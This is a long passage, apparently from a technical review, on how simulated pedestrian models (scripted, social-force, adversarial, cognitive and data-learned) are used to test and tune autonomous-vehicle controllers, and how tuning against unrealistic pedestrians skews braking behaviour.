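Most of the controllers described so far have never been used around real pedestrians. Researchers can't ask volunteers to step in front of moving cars, and dangerous encounters are extremely rare in ordinary driving, as *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2022) points out. Researchers therefore use pedestrian models, which are programs that simulate people. Most importantly, these models determine when the simulated person steps into the road. They do this in very different ways, and some don't take the car into account.

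### Walkers that follow a script

The simplest simulated pedestrian follows a fixed path at a constant speed, whatever the car does. Commercial simulators commonly include this type, according to Fonseca Alexandre de Oliveira, Schories and colleagues in *Simulation-Based Evaluation of a Generic Autonomous Emergency Braking System*. It moves like the dummy in the braking tests of Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme. The dummy crosses in a straight line at a steady speed, and the test designer chooses when it steps out.

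In the CARLA simulator, the user gives the default walker a destination and a top speed, and navigation software steers it there around nearby obstacles. Wang, Dogar and colleagues point out that the walker neither predicts the car's movement nor decides whether to cross, so it enters the road whenever its route leads there. Against CARLA's own car controller, it usually went first even when the time gap was only 6 seconds. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, found that CARLA's walkers gave way less than 20% of the time at every car speed and distance they examined. In drone recordings of real intersections, people moving slowly 3 to 5 m from a car gave way more than 80% of the time.

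Other scripted pedestrians wait for a trigger before they cross. In HABIT, the benchmark by Ramesh and colleagues, they gesture and shift their posture at the roadside until the car comes close enough or the scenario triggers them to cross. Their movements come from recordings of people, but their timing is backwards, because real people become less willing to step out as a car gets closer.

### Pushes and pulls

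In social-force models, which go back to work by Helbing and Molnár in 1995, imaginary forces move the simulated person. The destination pulls, while vehicles and other people push:

acceleration = (preferred velocity − present velocity) ÷ *τ* + pushes

The setting *τ* is the time the person takes to adjust their speed. If someone at the kerb wants to walk at 1.4 m/s and *τ* is half a second, the pull across the road is 2.8 m/s². If a car is 20 m up the road and the person stands 2 m to the side of its path, a push pointing straight away from the car acts almost entirely along the road, and only about a tenth of it acts back towards the pavement. Keeping the person at the kerb would therefore take a push of about 28 m/s². With a weaker push, they drift into the road at an angle.

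Modellers can prevent this with a separate rule for the kerb, as Yang and colleagues did in their 2020 simulations by giving each pedestrian a minimum acceptable gap. Pu and colleagues later tested that model on 67 recorded near misses, after adjusting it to other recordings from the same source. Its predicted paths were 2.1 m off on average and ended 4.3 m from the right place. The encounters last about 2.8 seconds on average, and a person walks about 4 m in that time. Unless errors in the car's path account for much of the 4.3 m error, the model did no better than a forecast that the pedestrian would stand still.

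### Pedestrians built to cause trouble

Researchers design some simulated pedestrians to make the car fail. In *Suicidal Pedestrian*, Yang (2023) trained one in CARLA by reinforcement learning, rewarding one version for any collision with the car and another for colliding at high speed. The agent can start almost anywhere near the car and move freely, so it steps into the road when a person would most want to stay out of it. It exposed wrong decisions in two driving systems trained by imitation. The agent isn't supposed to resemble a real person, so comparing it with human data would make little sense.

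The jaywalker model of Muktadir and Whitehead (2022) uses rules instead. The pedestrian is always in one of six states (initialising, waiting, crossing, frozen, survival or finished), and social forces move it within each state. The pedestrian can dash out, freeze in the middle of the road, or retreat. Retreating requires an extra force, because the ordinary push away from the car doesn't send a person back the way they came. *ChatScene* (2024) produces similar behaviour from written descriptions, such as a pedestrian who sprints out from behind a bus stop and stops in front of the car.

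Real pedestrians sometimes behave in similar ways. *Generative Pedestrian Behavior Modeling for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Urban Roads*, a later thesis by Muktadir (2024), sorts dangerous pedestrians into twelve types, including the drunk, the distracted, the indecisive and the child, with examples from videos. In one, a person talking to a taxi driver doesn't notice an approaching vehicle until it is very near, then jumps out of the way. The videos show that such behavior occurs, but not how often. In the 2022 model, the designer's settings determine its frequency.

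### Models of a mind

Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) combine several theories from psychology in COMMOTIONS, a model described in *Explaining human interactions on the road*. The simulated pedestrian judges a car's distance from how far below the horizon it appears, with a random error in the angle. If the pedestrian's eyes are 1.6 m above the ground, a half-degree error misplaces a car at 20 m by about 2.5 m and a car at 50 m by about 19 m. The pedestrian combines successive glimpses to estimate the car's position and speed.

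The pedestrian then estimates how good it would be to go first or second after each possible change of pace, allowing for how the driver would probably respond. These estimates build up over time:

accumulated value = (1 − Δ*t* ÷ *T*) × previous accumulated value + (Δ*t* ÷ *T*) × latest estimate

Here Δ*t* is the length of a time step and *T* sets how slowly the evidence builds up. The pedestrian changes pace only when another option's accumulated value exceeds that of carrying on by a set margin, so they rarely step into the road because of a single misleading glimpse. Pedestrians differ because each has their own settings, and the same pedestrian acts differently on different occasions because the noise differs.

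The model explains why people slow down before a gap that is long enough to cross. A pedestrian is as likely to estimate the car's arrival too early as too late, but a car that comes earlier than expected is far worse than one that comes later. The uncertainty therefore lowers the value of walking straight out.

Markkula and colleagues kept only versions of the model that reproduced five known patterns, such as people setting off before a yielding car has fully stopped. They then compared these versions with 7,200 trials in which 60 people crossed a virtual road. When the car yielded, people set off either early or when it had almost stopped. Only versions that both combined glimpses and built up evidence gradually reproduced this split. In a second experiment, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian in linked simulators 1,280 times. The model predicted who went first without having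 been fitted to those data. This test is demanding by the standards of the field, but the encounters were simple, and Markkula and colleagues had already removed versions in which the agents tended to get stuck at a standstill.

Wang, Dogar and colleagues put the model into the CARLA simulator and found that its pedestrians crossed first about 10% of the time when the car was 6 seconds away and almost always when it was 18 seconds away. They started 2 m back from the kerb, so a 6-second gap had shrunk to about 4.5 seconds by the time they reached the road.

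The German company cogniBIT sells a cognitive model of pedestrians that simulates eye movements and a limited field of vision. Users adjust five settings: physical limitations, activity, disregard for rules, caution and aggression. Fonseca Alexandre de Oliveira and colleagues, one of whom works for cogniBIT, ran the model in front of a simulated car. Disregard for rules led to collisions and caution prevented them. This confirms that the settings work as labelled, but not that any mix of them matches a real population.

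### The September 2026 model

The cognitive models above mostly cover the decision to start crossing, but Wang, Ebel and colleagues built one that covers the whole crossing on multi-lane roads. Its simulated pedestrian sees at most two approaching vehicles per lane, within 70 m, and judges their distance with angular noise, as in COMMOTIONS. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, then estimates each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration from these observations.

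The simulated pedestrian chooses every 0.3 seconds whether to stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. A new action takes effect after a delay that averages 0.35 seconds. If a car speeds up just after a decision, the pedestrian typically can't respond for about 0.65 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels more than 5 m.

The simulated pedestrian learns when to cross by trial and error, guided by rewards, rather than following a rule for how long a gap in traffic must be. It trains in the CARLA simulator among 35 to 45 vehicles that travel at 20 to 50 km/h and don't give way to it.

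| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the other side | +40 |
| Colliding with a vehicle | −120 |
| Each second that passes | −0.2 |
| Coming within 3 m of a vehicle | −3 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Stepping back | −0.1 |
| Each 1% of the crossing completed | +0.05 |

These numbers imply how much risk the pedestrian will take to save time. A collision leaves it 160 points worse off than a safe crossing, including the 40 points it fails to earn. Each second of waiting subtracts 0.2 points directly. Waiting also delays the 40 points, and training discounts rewards by 1% per step of delay. If a step is one decision, this takes off about another 1.3 points per second. A collision is therefore as bad as roughly 100 seconds of waiting, and the pedestrian should accept about a 1% chance of one to save a second. The penalty for near misses makes it somewhat more careful. Even so, official US values make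 a collision at 30 km/h hundreds of thousands of times worse, relative to waiting, than these rewards do.

Wang, Ebel and colleagues tested the trained pedestrian for ten behaviours that earlier studies had found in people. Some tests used 6,000 random crossings in light, medium and dense traffic, and the others used 100 controlled trials per condition. The odds in the table are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

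| What people do | What the simulated pedestrian did |
|---|---|
| Hesitate more at the kerb in denser traffic | Odds 11.7 times higher per traffic level |
| Accept a gap after waiting that they first refused | Acceptance rose with waiting time |
| Accept long time gaps more often than short ones | Same pattern |
| Accept a given time gap more often when the car is faster | Same pattern |
| Set off sooner when a yielding car approaches slowly | Same pattern |
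| Set off sooner when a yielding car stops farther away | Same pattern |
| Turn back after stepping out, more in denser traffic | Odds 2.8 times higher per level |
| Run or step back when danger arises | Both more common when a car was under 5 seconds away |
| Cross in one go in light traffic | Less common as traffic grew |
| Cross lane by lane in dense traffic | Odds 2.3 times higher per level |

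The tests cover a wide range, but most check only that the behaviour changes in the right direction. Human data were available for gap acceptance and for yielding cars, and in both cases the timing differed from people's, partly because the pedestrians started from different positions. The last two rows are one test, since every crossing is either in one go or in stages. The second row may not describe people in general, since field studies of waiting have produced conflicting results.

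In 10,000 runs, the new model's pedestrian crossed safely in 82.3%, did not cross within the one-minute limit in 10.2%, and collided with a vehicle in 7.5%. CARLA's walker collided in 23.3% of 2,000 runs in the same traffic. The new model is clearly better, but its collision rate is still far higher than in real life. At 7.5%, someone who made ten such crossings a week would collide with a car about every nine days. The small penalty for collisions in the rewards and cars that don't give way probably both contribute to this.

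On a map it had not seen in training, the simulated pedestrian crossed safely almost as often (82.1%) but collided more often (9.5%). Further training there raised safe crossings to 86.3% and cut collisions to 8.2%, still slightly above the rate on the first map. Wang, Ebel and colleagues also moved the pedestrian to a setting with fewer, slower cars that gave way much more often. After extra training, it hesitated, turned back and ran less often, and walked straight across more often. They describe this as adapting to local traffic norms, but the pedestrian's preferences stayed the same, so the experiment can't represent two cities where people react differently to identical traffic.

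### Learning from recorded near misses

In a paper published in May 2026, Pu and colleagues trained a simulated car and a simulated pedestrian together to reproduce 336 real near misses between turning cars and pedestrians, taken from drone recordings. They then trained both further in the CARLA simulator, with penalties for collisions, and used them to generate 198,157 new encounters.

The simulated pedestrian uses avoidance behaviour learned from people only when it and the vehicle are on course to collide within 5 seconds. Until then, a script moves it toward the far side at a random speed between 1 and 4 m/s.

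On the 67 near misses kept out of training, the paths generated by Pu and colleagues' model were 7 cm off on average, compared with 2.1 m for the social-force model. Markkula and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of score, because a model can follow recorded paths closely without interacting as people do. Pu and colleagues also found that the median shortest time-to-collision was 2.01 seconds in both the recorded and the generated encounters, and that pedestrians gave way at similar speeds and distances in both. They then showed twelve videos, viewed from above, to 51 people with a background in transport and kept the ratings of the 44 whose answers looked attentive. On a five-point scale of realism, the generated encounters scored within 0.01 of real ones, while CARLA's scored about 1.6 points lower.

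The comparisons of severity and yielding are weaker than they look because they use the same set of recordings that trained the model. The videos show four scenes from overhead, which hides faces and posture. All the generated encounters involve right turns at two intersections, and the analysis of how speed affects conflicts covers speeds only up to 4 m/s (14 km/h). These results don't show how the model would behave in front of a car driving straight down a street at 30 km/h.

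Researchers can use virtual reality to record rare behaviour without endangering anyone. In *JaywalkerVR*, Mukoya, Weng and colleagues (2024) had real people cross simulated traffic and added the recordings to the training data of prediction models. The models' errors in predicted position fell by 10.7% and their collision rate by 4.9%. Wang's (2026) University of Leeds thesis combines the cognitive and data-based approaches. In one study, simulated pedestrians and vehicles learn together under human limits on perception and movement, and their yielding and changes of speed closely match patterns in recorded traffic.

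### What the models leave out

COMMOTIONS and the September model both simulate one person at a time, so neither can reproduce how a companion's crossing leads people to accept shorter gaps. Both also leave out eye contact and local custom, though the September model can be trained in different traffic.

Simulations usually model children's bodies but not their behaviour. The child figures in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* test whether the car recognises a child, but they follow a script. Muktadir lists models of children and of impaired people as future work. One video in the thesis shows an adult pulling children on a sled across a two-lane road. The children fall off in the first lane, and the adult notices only after reaching the other side. One child runs across, the other fails to get up, and the adult walks back into the road to fetch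 them. The September model ends the run when the pedestrian reaches the far pavement, so its pedestrians never fall or go back for someone else.

These models also do not cover cases like the nine-year-old who crossed between queuing vehicles in Santa Monica. The September model's pedestrian walks the length of a marked crosswalk and cannot reason about hidden traffic.

### Are hostile pedestrians a fair test?

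Gaps like these are the best reason to simulate hostile pedestrians. A tester can check whether a vehicle can stop for a child who runs out between two cars without understanding why a child would do that. *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* argues that agents that aim for collisions find failures that realistic agents miss. Hostile agents also find failures faster. If one person in 50,000 dashes out, a faithful simulation needs about 50,000 runs to produce one dash, while a hostile one produces a dash every time.

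The failures can also occur outside simulation. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes trials on a closed road in which a pedestrian suddenly emerged from hiding. The vehicle reacted too late in 11 of 15 runs (73.3%), even though the testers had limited its speed. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%, but even 45% would be alarming. The vehicle is not identified, so it may be much worse than the AVs now in service.

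The main objection to testing with hostile simulated pedestrians is that it doesn't measure how often a controller would hit real ones. Suppose a controller hits 40% of the people who dash out and one in a million of everyone else. If one person in 50,000 dashes, it hits about 9 people per million encounters. A test in which half the pedestrians dash would give a collision rate of 20%, more than 20,000 times too high. A test in which no one dashes would give a rate of one per million, which is nine times too low and makes the controller look safer than it is.

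Some hostile encounters also make a collision unavoidable. No controller can stop a car travelling at 30 km/h for someone who appears 4 m ahead, so hitting them reveals no fault in the controller, except perhaps in its approach speed. *Generating Useful Accident Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, 2022) deals with this by checking that each generated collision has a "solution", meaning a way for the car to avoid it. The method starts from recorded scenes and uses a model of real traffic to keep the altered movements plausible.

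Searching for likely failures addresses frequency more directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) varies the simulated surroundings of a car approaching a crosswalk to find the most probable way it could crash. Wang, Dogar and colleagues searched for the most dangerous timing for each of 100 simulated COMMOTIONS individuals, none of whom was trying to collide. Eight had encounters with a post-encroachment time under 1.5 seconds, and even they did so only some of the time.

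Both searches are limited by the model that supplies the probabilities. If COMMOTIONS doesn't include children running after a ball, the most dangerous encounter the searches find with it won't include one either. A hostile test doesn't have this limitation, but converting its results into a collision rate requires a measured frequency for each kind of behaviour. If a pedestrian dashes out in one encounter in 50,000, estimating that rate to within about a third takes ten observed dashes, or half a million recorded encounters. A car that passes ten people at the kerb per mile would record that many in 50,000 miles. Waymo's cars have driven thousands of times that distance, so operators of large fleets probably already have the data needed to weight hostile tests properly.

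## What goes wrong when a controller is tuned against the wrong pedestrian?

Developers use simulated pedestrians both to test a controller and to tune it, which means running it with different settings on a set of scenarios and keeping the settings that score best. The scores only reflect how well the settings suit the pedestrians in those scenarios. A controller is overfitted if it does well with those pedestrians but worse with others because it was fitted to peculiarities that the others don't share.

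### How the pedestrian sets the braking distance

Suppose a controller's only setting is how close the car gets to a person at a crossing before it starts braking. The car travels at 30 km/h, and the developer wants the setting that loses the least time without a collision or hard braking. If every simulated person waits whenever a car is near, braking only wastes time, so tuning picks the shortest distance allowed, say 4 m. On a real street, the car would cover those 4 m during its half-second reaction time and, still at full speed, hit someone who stepped out.

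If the simulated people step out regardless of the car, it needs at least about 18 m to stop without braking hard, so the controller is tuned to 18 m. That car is safe, but where 98 in 100 people at the kerb are only waiting, it brakes for all of them.

The simulated pedestrian's reactions to the car also affect the tuned braking distance. In a real encounter, both sides usually contribute to the safety margin, with the pedestrian hurrying, slowing or stepping back and the driver slowing down. Tuning against a simulated pedestrian who never reacts makes the car start braking farther away, because it must provide the whole margin, while tuning against one who always makes room lets it start braking closer.

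The scoring rule determines which simulated pedestrians have the most influence on the tuning. If the controller has to pass every scenario, the most demanding pedestrian sets the braking distance, however rare such people are on the street. If the developer averages the score over all scenarios, typical pedestrians have the most influence, and a rare collision may hardly change the result.

### The same car with two kinds of pedestrian

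Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) test this problem most directly, in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*. In the first part of the study, a simulated car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h while one pedestrian stood 2 m back from the kerb. The pedestrian was either CARLA's default walker, which follows a route without deciding whether to cross, or COMMOTIONS, the cognitive model by Markkula and colleagues. The car used either CARLA's built-in controller, which stops for obstacles within a set distance, or Autoware, which has its own perception and planning. Each of the four pairings ran 20 times at each of four starting time gaps (6, 10, 14 and 18 seconds), for 320 runs in all. With COMMOTIONS, each set of 20 runs consisted of five simulated individuals crossing four times each.

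How often the car braked hard depended on the pedestrian model. With CARLA's controller and a 6-second gap, the car braked hard in over 80% of runs with the default walker and in under 20% with the COMMOTIONS pedestrian. A developer who tested only with the default walker would conclude that the controller brakes too late and lengthen its braking distance, while one who tested only with COMMOTIONS would probably leave it alone. With Autoware and COMMOTIONS, the car almost never braked hard.

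The COMMOTIONS pedestrians had no collisions with either controller, while the default walker had several, mostly at gaps of 10 to 14 seconds. These collisions are odd because someone who sets off at once and walks at 1.4 m/s is clear of the car's path in about 4 seconds, so a car 10 seconds away should miss them easily. The walkers probably set off late or took an awkward route. CARLA can also place its walker only at the nearest point on a predefined path, so the two kinds of pedestrian did not always start from the same spot. The absence of collisions with COMMOTIONS is also weak evidence of safety, since 80 collision-free runs per controller are compatible with a true collision rate of almost 4%.

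### Looking for risky people who aren't trying to be hit

The second part was the search, described earlier, for dangerous timings among 100 COMMOTIONS individuals, with CARLA's controller driving the car. For each person, Wang and colleagues tried 60 starting gaps between 6 and 18 seconds and looked for the lowest post-encroachment time (PET). They chose the gaps by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a curve to the results so far and uses it to pick the next value to try. PET fell below 1.5 seconds for eight individuals, usually when the starting gap was between 6 and 10 seconds.

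Some other pedestrians had their lowest PET, about 4 seconds, when the car started more than 15 seconds away. These cautious, slow walkers set off so late that even a distant car had come fairly close by the time they crossed.

Tuning used the eight risky cases. These are more plausible than cases in which a pedestrian aims for the car, because the danger comes from ordinary differences in perception, pace and caution, combined with bad timing.

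### Tuning one setting three ways

In the third part, Wang and colleagues tuned the braking distance at which CARLA's controller starts an emergency stop. They tuned it separately on three sets of equal size. One contained the eight risky encounters, one contained random COMMOTIONS individuals at random starting gaps, and one used the hostile jaywalker of Muktadir and Whitehead.

For each set, the search tried 60 braking distances between 4 and 25 m. It rejected any distance that led to a PET under 1.5 seconds or a deceleration above 2.5 m/s² in even one encounter. Of the rest, it kept the one with the lowest average vehicle time lost. Every car then faced the same 100 COMMOTIONS individuals, each at the starting gap the search had found most dangerous for that individual.

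| Encounters used for tuning | Mean PET | Minimum PET | Hard-braking rate | Vehicle time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Human-like, risky | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Human-like, random | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Hostile jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

The car tuned on the hostile jaywalker braked hard more than twice as often and lost five times as much time as the one tuned on risky human-like cases. Wang and colleagues explain that the jaywalker's exaggerated behaviour led the search to a much longer braking distance, so the car braked too early for people who posed little danger. They don't report the distances. The car tuned on random cases was smooth and quick, but its closest encounter fell below the 1.5-second limit.

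The rarity of risky cases explains that failure. Only 8 of the 100 individuals were risky, and mostly in a third of the range of starting gaps, so a random individual at a random gap is risky less than 3% of the time. Eight random draws have at most about a one in five chance of including such a case, and it would take about 110 draws to raise that chance to 95%. Choosing risky cases deliberately gives the same information in far fewer runs.

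### How much the comparison proves

All four cars were tested with COMMOTIONS pedestrians, and two of them had been tuned on the same model. Only the jaywalker-tuned car met a kind of pedestrian it hadn't been tuned for. Nobody ran the reverse test, with all four cars facing hostile jaywalkers, and the jaywalker-tuned car might well have done best there. The results may therefore show only that each car does best with the pedestrians it was tuned for. How well they apply to real streets depends on how closely COMMOTIONS resembles real pedestrians. The model is well supported for one adult at a simple crossing, but it leaves out companions, children and obstructed views.

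The eight risky cases used for tuning were also among the 100 test cases. They make up only 8% of the averages, but they include the encounters most likely to produce the minimum PET. The minimum of 1.80 seconds is the main evidence that risky cases are better for tuning than random ones, but it partly reflects performance on cases already used to tune the controller. Each row's minimum also depends on a single encounter.

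The comparison with the default setting is also unfair because the search chose each person's starting gap as the worst one for the default car. Changing the braking distance changes the timing of the encounter, so the same gap is unlikely to be the worst one for a tuned car. The default car's PET was also low partly by chance. It was the lowest of 60 noisy results, and a repeat with the same controller would probably come out higher. Both effects exaggerate the benefit of tuning, but they don't favour any of the three tuned cars over the others.

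Tuning on risky cases raised the mean PET by about 2.5 seconds, yet the car lost only 0.05 seconds on average. When a person crosses first and doesn't react to the car, PET can rise only by as much time as the car loses. Most of the extra margin must therefore have come from the simulated people, who may have crossed sooner or waited longer, or from better luck in the rerun. Between the random and jaywalker rows, PET rises by 0.20 seconds and time lost by 0.21, as one would expect if the jaywalker-tuned car's extra margin came entirely from its own delay.

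The tuning was noisy because each braking distance was tried only once in each encounter, and the pedestrian might behave differently on another try. A setting that breaks a limit 10% of the time has a 43% chance of passing all eight encounters, and the search tried 60 settings, so some could have passed by luck. Repeating the tuning with new random draws would show how much the chosen distance varies. Without that, the gap between 17% and 11% hard braking could easily be chance. The gap between 17% and 38% is too large to be chance in 100 encounters, but it comes from only one tuned setting of each kind.

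The over-cautious car lost a quarter of a second per encounter, about what it would lose by making one full, gentle stop every 17 encounters. The default car lost 0.12 seconds per encounter, so each hard braking delayed it by at most about 0.14 seconds. At 2.5 m/s², that corresponds to slowing by about 6 km/h and recovering, so most of these brakings were brief.

The study gives good evidence that the choice of simulated pedestrian changes the tuned controller, and that tuning against a hostile one can make the car brake too much. It gives weaker evidence that tuning on human-like risky cases makes a car safer. It gives no evidence about how real people would fare, since no real pedestrians took part.

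### Training the car and the pedestrians together

A developer can also let the simulated pedestrians learn alongside the car, as Aryan and colleagues did in the May 2026 study described earlier. They tested that car and one trained alone, each with scripted pedestrians who never wait and with pedestrians who had learned to wait. This separates what the car learned from what the pedestrians learned. The table gives the share of 500 runs that ended in a collision, with the share that reached the goal in brackets.

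| Car trained with | Tested with scripted pedestrians | Tested with pedestrians who learned to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted pedestrians | 20% (65%) | 16% (65%) |
| Learning pedestrians | 16% (76%) | 14% (78%) |

Training the car and the simulated pedestrians together cut collisions from 20% to 14%. About half of the reduction came from the car and half from the pedestrians, who had learned not to walk out in front of it. The pedestrians' half would disappear on a street, because real people haven't trained with the car. The pedestrians also earned a small bonus for waiting when the car approached fast, which made collisions easier for the car to avoid.

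This could have produced a car that relies on people getting out of its way. Against scripted pedestrians, however, its collision rate rose by only 2 percentage points, to 16%, an increase that could be chance in 500 runs. The car trained alone did worse against the same scripted pedestrians, even though it had trained with them. Variety in training may have helped more than familiarity with the test pedestrians. The test was mild, because both kinds of pedestrian walked the same routes on the same map and were equally likely to jaywalk.

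One result conflicts with the idea that the car had overfitted to people who use crosswalks, which the high share of collisions involving jaywalkers (62%) suggests. If the car rarely hit crosswalk users, removing jaywalking should have cut the collision rate from 16% to about 7%, but when Aryan and colleagues removed it, the rate fell only to 15%. Either the collisions moved to the crosswalks, or jaywalking was often present at a collision without being its main cause. The rate was still only 18% when 30% of crossings were jaywalking, but it reached 28% when half were, so the car tolerated a moderately different population, though its collision rate was already far too high.

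### Other tests that change the road users

Few tests swap pedestrian models between tuning and testing, but researchers have done the equivalent with simulated traffic. In a standard test for driving software, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the most relevant of these cars with ones trained on recorded traffic and reran the same planners. The table shows the overall scores, out of 100, on the harder set of scenes.

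| Planner | Rule-following traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Recorded human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Closed led PlanTF by 15 points in rule-following traffic but trailed it by 6 after the swap to learned traffic. PDM-Closed builds its plans with the same car-following rule that moved the traffic in the original test, so the cars around it drove much as it did. Jayaraman and colleagues' predictive controller had a similar advantage with its simulated pedestrians.

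A test that gives recorded human driving 69 points and a rule-based planner 75 probably measures how well a planner suits the simulator. But learned traffic isn't neutral either. Like the learned planners, it imitates recorded drivers, so it may favour those planners for the same reason that the old traffic favoured PDM-Closed. Many of the surrounding cars also still followed their recorded paths, which suits the human who drove among them. Testing in a third kind of traffic, unlike either group of planners, would help settle which ranking is right.

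*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving systems on 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The two routes in each pair had the same place and traffic, but one thing about the scene was changed to make the second unfamiliar. The share of routes completed without a serious error was on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar versions than on the familiar ones.

In one kind of unfamiliar scene, a small group of people walks along the car's lane, so the car has to follow slowly or overtake safely. SimLingo, a system that uses a vision-language model, fell from 98.5 to 19.7 on the combined score and hit someone in 87% of cases. Its written explanations often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there. It had apparently learned to slow down behind vehicles rather than behind anything in its lane.

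Better sensors wouldn't have solved the problem, because PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of everything in the scene from the simulator and its combined score still fell by 25%. A rule-based driver that Gerstenecker and colleagues adapted to the new scenes lost less than 2%, so the scenes were manageable. Changes the car should have ignored, such as a crowd standing on the pavement, caused smaller errors. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower, and the other strong systems kept their speed. Systems trained on familiar scenes therefore seem more likely to miss an unfamiliar danger than to brake for an unfamiliar bystander, at least in CARLA. The result for any one kind of scene is rough, because each kind has only about six pairs on average.

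These learned systems have millions of adjustable values, while Wang and colleagues tuned only a braking distance. At worst, tuning that one value makes it too long or too short for everyone. A controller with more settings can brake early for people who look likely to dash and drive on past the rest, which would reduce the trade-off. But it also has more ways to overfit to its simulated pedestrians, for example by relying on the exact speed at which they always approach the kerb.

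### Hostile training without over-caution

Training against hostile road users doesn't always make a controller timid. In reinforcement learning, it does the most harm when a collision is unavoidable. The controller gets the same large penalty whether it brakes, steers or carries on, so the run doesn't show which action was better. The controller can only learn to avoid such situations, usually by driving slowly or not at all.

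Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, tested this with hostile vehicles. They adjusted a program that generates attacks to favour those that an expert driving program could escape. The share of escapable attacks rose from 96% to 99.9%, while the encounters stayed about as close on average. The table shows how cars trained in each way drove in ordinary traffic.

| Training scenes | Crash rate | Share of route completed |
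|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% |
| With unrestricted attacks | 16.0% | 75.7% |
| With escapable attacks | 14.8% | 77.8% |
| With escapable attacks the car was likely to fail | 11.8% | 79.3% |

Unrestricted attacks improved both figures over recorded traffic, so they didn't make this car over-cautious. This may be because only 4% of them were impossible to escape. Removing the impossible ones helped a little more, though the difference in crash rate is smaller than the variation between training runs. The clearest gain came from choosing scenes that the car was likely to get wrong at its current stage of training.

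The expert program knew the other vehicles' future movements, so it escaped some attacks that a car without that knowledge could not. This difference is crucial for pedestrians, because a car that knows a child will run out from behind a van can always avoid the child by stopping early. A fair filter would test whether a car with a normal reaction time and an ordinary view could have avoided the person at a reasonable approach speed. Someone still has to decide what speed is reasonable, which was the main dispute about the Santa Monica crash.

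The proportion of hostile scenes in training also matters. In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave three driving systems extra training in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available hostile scenes, each with a dangerous vehicle, replaced their ordinary versions. In a test that checked the systems' planned paths on hostile scenes without letting them drive, all three had the fewest collisions after training at 100%, about 9% to 12% fewer than at 0%. When the systems drove in simulation, they scored highest at 25% or 50%. UniAD, for example, scored 0.33 at 0% and 0.41 at 25%. The driving test had only ten scenarios, so the best proportion is uncertain, but the results suggest that the training that most reduces collisions on hostile test scenes doesn't necessarily produce the best driving.

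### Mixing pedestrians in realistic proportions

A tuning set can contain many hostile pedestrians without treating them as common. The developer gives each run a weight:

weight = share of such people on the street ÷ share of such people in the tuning set

If one person in 50,000 dashes into the road but half of the tuning runs contain a dash, each run with a dash is weighted by 1/25,000 and each ordinary run by about 2. The developer then chooses the setting with the lowest weighted total of expected harm and delay. Including many dashes gives a precise estimate of how the car handles them, and the weights keep them from dominating the choice.

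This requires a different scoring rule from the one Wang and colleagues used. If a setting has to pass every encounter, the weights have no effect, because a single failure rules the setting out, however rare that kind of pedestrian is.

Weighting can also change how we judge the over-cautious car, the one tuned on jaywalkers. Compared with the car tuned on risky human-like cases, it lost 0.2 seconds more per encounter and braked hard in 21 more encounters out of 100. At the official US value of time, the delay costs one rider about 0.12 cents. If each hard stop carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $50,000 rear-end collision, as in the earlier invented example, the extra hard braking costs about 10.5 cents. Suppose, again as an invented figure, that the longer braking distance prevents a collision in one dash out of ten. With a collision at 30 km/h valued at $460,000, the extra caution saves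 more than it costs if more than about one person in 430,000 dashes out.

At a dash frequency of one in 50,000, the car that looked over-cautious would be a much better choice. Almost all of its cost comes from hard braking rather than delay, so the obvious improvement is to make it slow earlier and more gently. This calculation applies figures from unusually tight encounters to ordinary ones, so it shows how the answer depends on how often pedestrians dash, but it shouldn't be used to pick a setting.

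The weights are only as accurate as the counts used to set them. A developer who isn't sure whether dashes are one in 50,000 or one in 500,000 can tune for both and compare the braking distances. Better counts are worth collecting only if the distance changes a lot. The mixture of pedestrians also varies by place and time. A street outside a school has many more children at 8:30 than at noon.

### Keeping one pedestrian model in reserve

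Developers can detect overfitting by testing on a pedestrian model that wasn't used in tuning. They could test each of Wang and colleagues' three tuned cars against COMMOTIONS, the hostile jaywalker and a third model not used to tune any of the cars. With 100 encounters for each of the nine combinations, this would take 900 runs, compared with 6,000 for the search over the 100 individuals. If the car tuned on risky human-like cases also did well with the third model, the case for that method would be much stronger.

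The September 2026 pedestrian model by Wang, Ebel and colleagues is a candidate for the third. Its simulated pedestrians step back, run and cross lane by lane, behaviors that a controller tuned on simpler models may never have encountered. Wang, Ebel and colleagues argue that simulators with scripted pedestrians may underestimate risk because those pedestrians never hesitate or retreat.

However, the model isn't fully independent of COMMOTIONS, because it takes its account of visual error from Markkula and colleagues. A controller that exploits a flaw in that account could pass both tests. Adding a model learned from recordings, such as the one by Pu and colleagues, would make the reserve set stronger because that model has different weaknesses.

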